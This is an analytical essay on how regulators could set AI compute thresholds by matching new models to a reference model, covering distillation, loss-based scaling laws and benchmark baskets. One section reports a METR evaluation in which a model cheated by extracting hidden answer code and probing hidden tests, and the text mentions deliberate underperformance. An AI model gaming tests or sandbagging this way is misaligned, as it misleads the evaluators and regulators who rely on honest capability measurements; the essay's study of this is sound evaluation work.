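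Inference compute is better accounted for in the match test than in the threshold. The regulator could leave the threshold in training compute and set a ceiling on the compute a new model may use per task, based on what a plausible attacker would spend. R would keep the budget it had when it was first tested. Fixing the ceiling in FLOP instead of dollars would stop cheaper chips from moving the threshold, at least until the regulator replaced R. The ceiling should cover the whole task, including failed attempts, because a limit on each attempt does little if the model may try a thousand times.

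### How to score a model that cheats

Models sometimes get a high score without doing the task. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

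METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of this model.

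Suppose R has a time horizon of 20 hours. By the central estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol falls short of R if cheating counts as failure and exceeds it under the other two treatments. A regulator that required proof of a match would not find it under either of the first two treatments, because both intervals include values below 20 hours.

All three ways of scoring cheating runs have a weakness. Counting them as failures can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving them out removed all of METR's data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding flaws in a testing system may itself be a worrying skill. For a threshold that applies to everyone, counting cheating as failure seems safest because it is the least likely to produce a false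 match. When cheating is common, though, the regulator would do better to repair the tasks and test both models again. METR notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so both should be the same for R and the new model wherever possible.

### Distilled copies

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Davidson and colleagues estimate a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 for a small model trained on a larger model's detailed explanations. Pistillo and Villalobos likewise estimate that distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about 10.

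Suppose the reference model, R, took 10^26 FLOP to train, and a developer uses it as the teacher for a student that takes 10^25 FLOP and equals R on every test. The student counts as a match because a match depends on what a model can do, not how it learned. But only a developer with a teacher as good as R can build R's equal with 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold fell to 10^25, it would also cover companies that train from scratch with that amount and get a much weaker model.

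Adding the teacher's training compute would bring the student's total to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. This is more than R used, so the threshold would not fall. Counting only the compute that the teacher used to write the training examples would make almost no difference. A teacher that uses 10^12 operations for each fragment of text and writes ten billion fragments uses 10^22 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of its own training compute. Recital 111's reference to synthetic data seems to cover the compute used to write the examples, but it does not obviously cover the teacher's training compute.

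Including the teacher's training compute also has problems. The same 10^26 FLOP would be counted in the total of every student trained on the teacher's outputs. A developer that bought those outputs from another company might not know how much compute the teacher's training took.

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two ways to cover students directly. The law could regulate any student whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could apply a threshold 10 times lower to distilled models. The first rule would also cover students that learned very little from their teachers. The second assumes that every student saves 10 times the compute, when the estimated saving is "up to" 10 times. With either rule, the regulator could still leave distilled models out when it looks for the least compute needed to match R. The general threshold would then be based on training from scratch, and a separate rule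 would cover students.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered models distilled from such a model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

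That definition made coverage depend on a match but set no test, margin or conditions for establishing one. A developer whose student scored 6 points below its teacher could have argued that the two weren't similar, so the student wasn't a distilled model under the law. But the same student might have scored as well as the teacher with different tools or a larger inference budget.

New York soon removed both the distillation clause and the dollar thresholds for models from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. Governor Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, and it applies from January 2027. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning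 or other material change. The total doesn't appear to include the teacher's training, so a student trained with 10^25 FLOP would fall outside the law however capable it was.

### What the definition has to fix in writing

The EU's Code of Practice sets a standard for elicitation in Appendix 3.2 of its safety and security chapter. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to keep a low risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, including the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They should match the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage, and test the model with tools and software that match those it is likely to have in use.

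This is a sensible standard for judging one model's risks, but it isn't precise enough for comparing two. State-of-the-art methods improve every year, so a new model tested in 2028 would have better elicitation than an R tested in 2026. Two competent teams could also both meet the standard and get different scores. A workable definition of a match would have to settle at least the following points before testing begins:

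1. **Version.** Both models are post-trained, with refusals and filters off. The new model's total includes the compute for all of its training.
2. **R's set-up.** The regulator keeps R's harness, tools, prompts and settings along with the model, and runs R on any new test exactly as it did at the start.
3. **The new model's set-up.** The new model may use its developer's harness and any tool on a published list. The rules also say how much time testers may spend on prompting and fine-tuning.
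4. **Inference compute.** Each task has a ceiling in FLOP that covers every attempt.
5. **Cheating.** The rules define it, count it as failure, and state how much of it makes a result invalid.
6. **Distillation.** Models that learned from a stronger teacher don't help to set the general threshold.

Letting testers choose the set-up can also produce false matches. If they try 20 models that all fall just short of R, in five set-ups each, they have 100 chances of a lucky pass instead of 20. They should use practice questions to choose each model's set-up, then run the model once on the actual test questions.

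## Matching on the prediction of held-out text

The simplest way to compare a new model with the reference model R is to measure how well each predicts text that neither has seen. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Held-out loss is a model's average error in predicting text that it was not trained on:

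L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, xᵢ is the token at position i, and p is the probability the model gave it, given the tokens before it. If a model gives each token in the text a probability of one in four, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e^L, or 4 in this example. Lower is better on both scales, so a new model matches R if its loss is no more than a set margin above R's.

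### Why the loss has to be converted to bits per byte

Developers cut text into tokens in different ways. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. To compare models with different tokenizers, a tester can spread the loss over the bytes of the original text, a byte being the storage that one letter of English takes up:

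bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while model B has a loss of 2.3 nats per token and its tokens average 5 bytes. A scores 0.72 bits per byte and B scores 0.66, so B predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. Some researchers count characters instead of bytes. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), for example, multiplies the loss per token by a factor that reflects how tightly the tokenizer packs the text.

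The amount of earlier text a model can see also affects its score, because more context makes the next token easier to predict. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave every model tested the same window of 1,900 tokens. A regulator would do better to fix the window in bytes, because the average token covers more text in some models than in others.

### Reading a loss back as compute

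A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms are the errors from limited model size and limited training data.

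Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. With the best choice, the two error terms shrink at the same rate as the budget grows. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the result, which can be written with a constant k for each training method:

L − E = k / C^(ab/(a+b))

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) quote them in *Chinchilla Scaling*, include E = 1.69, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The exponent is then 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Solving for compute gives

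C = (k / (L − E))^(1/0.154) ≈ (k / (L − E))^6.5.

Because of the exponent of 6.5, a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in compute. Suppose R's loss is 1.90, of which only 0.21 is reducible. A 1% lower loss would be 1.881, with 0.191 reducible, and would take (0.21/0.191)^6.5, or about 1.85 times as much compute as R. A model with a 1% higher loss would need only about 57% of R's compute. Allowing a 1% margin above R's loss would therefore lower the threshold by more than 40%.

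The sensitivity also depends on E, which nobody can observe directly. Besiroglu and colleagues rebuilt 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, with exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, and traced most of the difference to rounding and to a fitting program that had stopped too early. With their values, only 0.083 of R's loss is reducible, and lowering the loss by 1% takes 4.3 times as much compute. A loss of 1.90 corresponds to about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP under the original published fit and about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the new one.

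Both of those figures are extrapolations. The original runs used models of up to about 16 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens, and even a run at the top of both ranges would have used only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs and looked for other curves that fitted the data at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. These curves implied amounts of compute that differed by factors of 14 to 146 for the same target loss beyond the data. Some of that spread came from imperfect fitting, but better fitting doesn't always remove it. On an artificial data set, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

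A regulator can decide whether a model matches R by comparing the two losses directly. It needs a scaling law to estimate the compute required to match R when nobody has built a model that only just does so. Suppose the best candidate took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and has a 1% lower loss than R. The estimated compute for equalling R is then 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP under the original fit and 7 × 10^24 FLOP under the new one. The regulator could narrow this range by getting results for several models trained with the same method, some slightly better than R and some slightly worse, and interpolating between them.

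Experiments with very small models provide evidence using less compute. Lourie and colleagues found that scaling laws hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single chip, if researchers try hundreds of training settings at each size. But they warn that extrapolating the loss from such models compounds small errors. They also limit their advice to changes in a model's design with the training data held fixed, so it doesn't cover improvements from better data.

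### What makes loss attractive

Loss usually falls smoothly as training compute rises, whereas an exam score can stay near chance and then climb quickly. Loss is also easy to measure, because the model only has to read a text once and nobody has to write questions or mark answers. It avoids most of the choices that complicate other tests, such as which prompts and tools to use and how to treat cheating. Huang and colleagues varied the length of their test text and found that the correlation between loss and benchmark scores stopped improving at about 3 million characters, roughly the length of a few long novels.

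A good score is also hard to fake if the text is new. A developer can train on old exam questions but not on articles written after training ended. For this reason, Huang and colleagues used web pages, computer code and mathematics papers from the most recent months available.

Even with these advantages, effective compute based on loss tracks risk only as well as training compute does, as Heim and Koessler point out. A threshold tied to R's loss would correct for more efficient training, but would otherwise be as rough a filter as one based on training compute.

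### Whether equal loss means equal ability

The tightest evidence comes from models that share their training data. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with the same collection of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and nearly the same design. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters and were trained on varying amounts of text. On each of 12 sets of tasks, including general knowledge, reading comprehension and school mathematics, models with equal loss got about the same score, whatever their size. For the three models trained on the most text, which the team tested repeatedly during training, the correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.83 to −0.99, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

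On four of the 12 sets, which covered exams and mathematics problems, no model did better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. That figure is specific to the text used, so it can't be compared with the 1.90 above. If R's loss were just below such a point, a model whose loss is within a small margin of R's could lack an ability that R has.

Huang and colleagues compared 31 published models from different organisations, with different tokenizers, designs and training data, which is closer to what a regulator would have to do. The correlation between bits per character and the average score on 12 benchmarks was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average to within about 3.1 percentage points. That is impressive for such a varied group, but individual comparisons could still be wrong. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, two models with equal loss would typically differ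 by about 4.4 points, and the new model would fall more than 5 points below R in about one pair in eight.

Training data probably explains why the first result is tighter than the second. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested what determines the relation between a model's loss on one text and its loss on other texts and tasks. It found that the relation depended on the training data, while model size, tokenizer and even large differences in design generally had little effect. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, fell on a single curve of task performance against bits per byte, which is good evidence for using bits per byte to compare variants of one recipe.

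Applying a compute threshold requires comparing R with models that other companies build years later with different data. Better data is also one of the main ways training becomes more efficient. So equal loss is the least reliable guide to equal ability in the cases where the threshold is supposed to fall.

Models can perform differently on later tasks even when they have the same data and the same loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) studied models trained to fill in missing words in artificially generated text, and tested how well simple classifiers could use what the models had learned. Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones did better by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on three kinds of text. The researchers also trained one model to be less useful for later tasks while keeping its loss low. Its loss was 3.206, compared with 3.204 for an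 ordinary model of the same size, but on one task it scored 42.3% and the ordinary model scored 49.2%.

These experiments show that models with equal loss can differ in ability, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice. The effect was strongest when models were close to the lowest possible loss, which Liu and colleagues could reach only because their text was artificial. It was smallest on the most realistic of the three kinds of text.

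### Which text to predict

A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well, so the choice of text can decide whether it matches R. Suppose R scores 0.60 bits per byte on web pages and 0.40 on code, and a new model scores 0.62 and 0.36. With equal weights, R averages 0.50 and the new model 0.49, so the new model matches. If web pages count for 80%, R averages 0.560 and the new model 0.568, so the new model fails if the test allows no margin.

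Huang and colleagues found that the text has to suit the ability being measured. Correlations were much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with the loss on general web pages, or general knowledge scores with the loss on code. For a task that involved solving mathematics problems by writing programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers worked better than either alone. A regulator could also use a mixture with published weights, but it would have to justify them, as it would for a set of exams.

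New text also gives recent models an unfair advantage. An R trained in 2026 would be worse at predicting names and events in an article from 2029, so its loss would rise although its abilities had not changed. A newer model could then match R just because its training data included more recent news. The regulator could avoid this by keeping an unpublished collection of text from when it chose R, or by favouring material that dates slowly, such as mathematics. But an old collection is suitable only while it stays private, and private text may be unlike what people usually write.

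### Post-training and access to probabilities

Post-training can make a model much more useful without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, because fine-tuning a model to answer requests changes how it predicts arbitrary text. A fine-tuned assistant might therefore do worse than its base model on this test but better on almost everything else.

Loss before post-training doesn't fully predict ability afterwards either. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in the strength of weight decay, a training setting that keeps their parameters small. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, models with lower initial loss usually did better, but in three of the five groups some did worse. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) notes similar doubts about tasks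 with long texts or many worked examples. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives more support for using loss as a predictor. Its models learned from records of human games and then solved puzzles from the same game. For a fixed amount of compute, the balance of model size and data that gave the lowest loss was close to the best for solving puzzles. Fine-tuning on correct moves then raised first-attempt scores at every model size.

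The usual reply is to test only base models, for both R and the new model. This makes the comparison fair, and the regulator would then count only the base model's training compute. Heim and Koessler prefer that way of counting anyway. They estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as the main training run. Excluding a small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14%. Those figures are from 2024, and developers may now use more compute than that to teach models to reason.

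But a loss test on base models misses any reduction in the compute needed that comes from better post-training. Even if new post-training methods improved capabilities as much as five times the compute would, the test would leave the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, because a new base model would predict text no better than older ones trained with the same compute. This seems the most serious objection to using loss as the only measure, and it grows stronger as post-training accounts for more of what models can do.

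Loss is hard for outsiders to calculate on closed models, because they need the probability that the model gave to each actual token in a chosen text. Companies that sell access to a model usually return the text it writes, perhaps with probabilities for a few likely tokens, and they often don't offer the base model. Heim and Koessler give limited access as one reason outsiders would struggle to assess effective compute.

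A regulator with legal powers could get around this. It could send the developer a new text and require it to report the total loss and the number of bytes, which would reveal very little about the model's design. The regulator would still need to check that the developer had run the right model and reported the true probabilities, because a developer that wanted to avoid a match could easily make its model look worse. An inspector could watch the test, for example.

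### How Ho and colleagues measured progress with loss

Loss is especially useful for measuring how fast a threshold should fall because researchers have reported it for many years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected results for about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. Each had been scored on at least one of three standard text collections, the Penn Treebank and two drawn from Wikipedia.

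The researchers started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and added the year of publication. In their version, each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying a model's size and its training data by constant factors. They tried about 90 variants of the formula and chose one that accurately predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. Their main estimate from this variant was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

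As a check, they also looked at how much compute later models had used to reach about the same loss as three older models, Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher. A threshold tied to a reference model would require a very similar comparison. The table applies each rate to a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP.

| Estimate by Ho and colleagues | Halving time | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 8.4 months | 5.1 × 10^24 |
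| Fast end of the interval | 4.5 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Slow end of the interval | 14.3 months | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Matching Megatron-LM | 14.9 months | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Matching GPT-2 | 5.9 months | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Matching Gopher | 6.9 months | 2.7 × 10^24 |

After three years, the fast and slow ends of the interval give thresholds that differ by a factor of about 45. Ho and colleagues don't rely on the three direct comparisons, because few later models had both a similar loss and a known amount of compute.

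Allowing for differences in tokenizers changed the halving time only slightly, to 8.0 months. The main formula leaves out the irreducible loss because the data were too noisy to estimate it well, but including it made little difference to the rate. Context length could be a larger source of error. By a rough calculation, the yearly fall in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the fall from better algorithms.

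A constant rate may also be the wrong model, because some improvements save more compute in large models than in small ones. Ho and colleagues calculate that following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on balancing model size and data cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and about 4 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model. They caution that their results are not compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out post-training, so it can't supply the rate for a threshold today. Later estimates mostly rely on benchmarks.

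### Effective compute in company safety policies

AI companies have used the same conversion to effective compute to choose checkpoints, the points during development at which they run safety evaluations on their own models. Heim and Koessler cite early safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from 2023 and 2024, as examples. Their account doesn't establish whether the companies' current policies still do this.

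Suppose a company runs its evaluations each time effective compute grows fourfold. If its methods have become twice as efficient since the last round, it must test again after only doubling its actual training compute. Engineers can track the loss during training and compare it with the curve for the older method. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' published values, a fourfold increase in effective compute would lower a loss of 1.90 to about 1.86, a drop of roughly 2%.

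A company can make this work more easily than a regulator can. It can use the same test text throughout, it knows what data went into each model, and it has its own earlier training runs for comparison. An error also matters less, since it only makes the company test somewhat too early or too late. If a regulator used the same calculation to set a threshold, an error of that size could decide which developers the law covers.

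## Matching on a basket of benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Testers can run it on a finished model, so it captures gains from post-training that a loss test misses. One benchmark covers only a narrow range of skills, so most proposals use a benchmark basket, a set of tests combined into one score by a stated rule. A new model matches the reference model R if its combined score is no more than a fixed margin below R's. The combining rule matters because a new model will usually beat R on some tests and lose on others.

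### From many scores to one

The simplest rule is to average the percentages, which anyone can check. But every model has to take every test, and a point gained on an easy test counts as much as one gained on a hard test. Tests on which scores vary widely also have more influence on the ranking. If all models score between 70% and 75% on general knowledge but between 20% and 90% on mathematics, the average mostly ranks them by mathematics.

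Principal components analysis (PCA) starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. It usually rescales the columns to the same mean and spread, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, every weight is positive and the first component serves as a measure of general ability. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The weights reflect which scores rise and fall together in a particular group of models, not how much each skill matters to society.

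Item response theory comes from psychology, where researchers developed it to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains. It assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it changes faster around that point when the slope is steeper. With a slope of 1.5, a model of ability 1 scores about 82% on a test of difficulty 0 and about 18% on a test of difficulty 2.

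The formula can also be used to calculate a model's ability from its score. Suppose model A took only the easy test and scored 82%, while model B took only the hard one and scored 18%. Both have an ability of 1, although their raw scores are 64 percentage points apart.

For this calculation, the regulator needs to know how difficult the tests are, which it learns from models that took both. If the slopes are equal, any model that scores 82% on one test and 18% on the other shows that the second is 2 units harder. If no model has taken both, nobody can tell whether B is a weak model or the test is hard.

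When the formula fits perfectly, a model's estimated ability doesn't depend on which tests it took, apart from sampling error. The manual for Stata, a statistics program, calls this property invariance. It holds only approximately for real models. For example, a model that is unusually good at programming will seem more able if it took mostly programming tests.

### Expressing a basket score as compute

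*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) tested how well a few numbers can summarise a model's scores on many benchmarks. It used the results of 77 base models on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%.

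The models belonged to 21 families, each a series of different-sized models from one developer. Within a family trained by a consistent method, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much compute they needed to reach a given score.

These lines allow a score to be expressed as compute. Ruan and colleagues ask how much compute a chosen family, in their case Llama 2, would need to match a given model:

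log(equivalent compute) = (score − b) / w

Here b and w are the intercept and slope of the family's line. Suppose a model in the family scores 0 when trained with 10^23 FLOP and 1 when trained with 10^24. A model from outside the family that scores 0.5 then matches a family model trained with about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the outside model took 10^23 FLOP to train, its method was about three times as efficient as the family's.

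This is effective compute, measured with a basket of benchmarks instead of loss. To set a threshold, a regulator would draw the line for the most efficient recent family and find the compute at which it reaches R's score. That would give an estimate even if no model in the family matched R's score exactly.

The study also provides evidence that results on a basket help predict performance on tasks outside it. It used 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to predict how 30 models trained with more compute would perform on such tasks. The components were much better predictors than training compute. A separate analysis used weaker models' results on tests of multi-step tasks to predict GPT-4's results accurately. All these models date from before reasoning models became common, so the relationships may have changed since.

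### The proposal for the Joint Research Centre

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) turned this method into a regulatory test for identifying models with high-impact capabilities as the AI Act defines them. They wrote the study as outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

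A benchmark should meet five conditions to qualify:

1. Researchers and developers generally accept it. Signs of this include more than 100 citations or regular use in companies' own comparisons.
2. It measures general capabilities or adds a skill that the rest of the basket lacks.
3. It isn't saturated. A test counts as saturated when the three most capable models are all within 1 percentage point of the highest possible score.
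4. It is public and easy to use, although the authority may also keep hidden questions.
5. It is affordable. As a rough guide, it should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days.

The proposed basket has six tests. MMLU-Pro covers knowledge in many subjects, and GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. The others are the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH, the programming test HumanEval, a 50-task sample of the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, and a reduced version of MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. The worked example uses only the first four.

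The authority keeps a table of models and scores, standardises each column and calculates the first component. With the proposal's example data, and scores written as fractions, the result is

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

The cut-off is the score of a model that the authority considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration, which scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four tests, for a combined score of 0.99. Nine of the 33 models in the table, including GPT-4o, reach that level. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the authority, but say that by July 2025 a more capable model, such as OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4, would have been more realistic.

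To save money, developers would run the cheapest tests first. A model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing, and the next stage would set minimum scores of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH. These figures are also illustrative. The paper also proposes a simpler score, which rescales each test to run from 0 to 1 and averages the results, using equal weights or weights chosen by the authority. According to the paper, this should lose very little, because each of the four tests had between 23% and 26% of the total weight in its PCA.

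They recommend updating the tests, the cut-off and the testing instructions every six months, so that the cut-off rises with the most advanced models. The AI Act's definition seems to call for such a moving standard. A compute threshold tied to R could use the same kind of score but keep R fixed.

### How much the example data can support

Hobbhahn and colleagues call their data a mock example and say that a real version would need to be much more rigorous. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The table also gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly more than the 73.0% for o1-preview. This is implausible, and errors like it affect the weights as well as the ranking. The first component explained 69% of the variation, less than in Ruan and colleagues' data.

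To test how stable the ranking was, the authors removed each of the four tests in turn, which reversed the order of only about 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs of models. Adding random errors of about 5 percentage points to every score had a similar effect. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes but describe the analysis as preliminary.

A measure of the whole ranking, however, gives little information about which models change sides, which is what matters for a legal cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just short of GPT-4o's 0.99. It would have matched GPT-4o if its GPQA-diamond score had been 1.6 percentage points higher, or about three more correct answers out of 198. If the two models' results are independent, sampling error on that test alone gives the difference between their combined scores a 90% interval of about ±0.27. Four models in the table are within that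 distance of GPT-4o. The example includes neither a margin nor a rule on who bears the burden of proof, so the regulator would have to add both.

The proposal acknowledges several other limits. It doesn't address whether the method is suitable for deciding that a model poses systemic risk. Nobody has fully shown what the components mean, and the results depend on which models and benchmarks go into the table. The proposal therefore says that any policy using the method should let regulators replace it when better methods become available.

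### Weights as a policy choice

The same data show how much the weights matter. The table below uses plain averages of the published scores and treats GPT-4o as R, with no margin.

| Model | Equal weights | Mathematics counted twice | Mathematics left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (R) | 63.8% | 60.6% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.4% | 65.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.7% | 63.8% | 66.2% |
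| Mistral Large | 63.5% | 61.9% | 66.1% |

With equal weights, two of the three other models match GPT-4o. All three match it if mathematics counts twice, and none does if the basket leaves mathematics out. Each weighting is defensible, and more accurate testing wouldn't show which is right.

The weights that PCA calculates still depend on which tests and models somebody chose to put in the table. A basket with four mathematics tests and one biology test will mostly measure mathematics under either method. PCA can also give the most dangerous skill a low weight because that skill varies independently of the others.

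A regulator would do better to publish simple weights with its reasons for them. It should fix both the weights and the margin before it sees the scores. With any weighted sum, strength in one domain can still make up for weakness in another unless the regulator adds separate requirements for each.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, publishes the most developed basket of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combined 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, and its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

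The method applies the formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. A program adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so the scale needs fixed points. The paper gives a common-sense test called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

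A single ability number predicted benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. Its errors followed patterns, however. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

The weights depend partly on how designers group their questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, it would count about twice as much, even though the questions were the same. The researchers suggest fitting the formula to individual questions to avoid this, but question-level results aren't available for many benchmarks.

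### Reading the index back as compute

To estimate compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

ability = k × ln F + b

Better methods raise b. The average k across three families of Llama models was 0.168. At that value, a difference of 0.1 in ability corresponds to e^(0.1/0.168), or about 1.8 times as much compute, so a margin of 0.1 would lower a threshold by about 45%. The paper estimates the ability of o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a gap of more than 0.1.

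The central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of k = 6 each year. Estimates of k differed across the three Llama families, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 4.6 × 10^23 at the central rate, stay at 10^26 at the low end, and fall to 8 × 10^20 at the high end. This range is far too wide to put into law.

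The researchers also tried a method much closer to the design of a threshold tied to a reference model. They grouped models of similar ability and looked for later models that used less compute than any earlier one in the group. The yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but they consider the method quite unreliable.

One of their examples shows why. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, but used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 240-million-fold improvement. A regulator wouldn't extrapolate like that, but if Grok 4 had been R, the threshold would have fallen to about a fifth of its level in about a month. Most of that fall would have come from how the two companies chose to use their compute, and little from a month's progress in methods. Even so, the lower figure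 would be a better estimate of the least compute needed to match R.

### Uncertain scores and new editions

Index scores have wide intervals around them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval spans nearly 7 points, and Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are only about 8 points apart. Seven points corresponds to four to six times as much training compute, by a rough conversion that uses the two anchor models and the average k.

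Scores also change after publication. Epoch AI fits the formula to all the data at once, so adding new models or test results can shift the score of a model whose own results haven't changed. If a model's score rose from 142.3 in one edition to 142.7 in the next, the change would be small, equivalent to perhaps 10% in compute, but it could still move the model across a legal threshold.

A regulator can reduce this problem by estimating the scores of R and the new model in the same edition and comparing them. A threshold of "at least as capable as R" is safer than one of "at least 142.3", because R's score changes when the scale does. The comparison can still change if new tests favour one of the two models. For legal certainty, the regulator could freeze an edition for a set period and apply each update only to later decisions.

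### Saturated tests

A test can separate two models only if its difficulty is close to their abilities. On a test with a slope of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, a model of ability 4 scores 99.8% and a model of ability 5 scores 99.9%. On a test with the same slope and a difficulty of 4, they score 50% and 82%. A test that is too hard also fails to separate models, because they all score near zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

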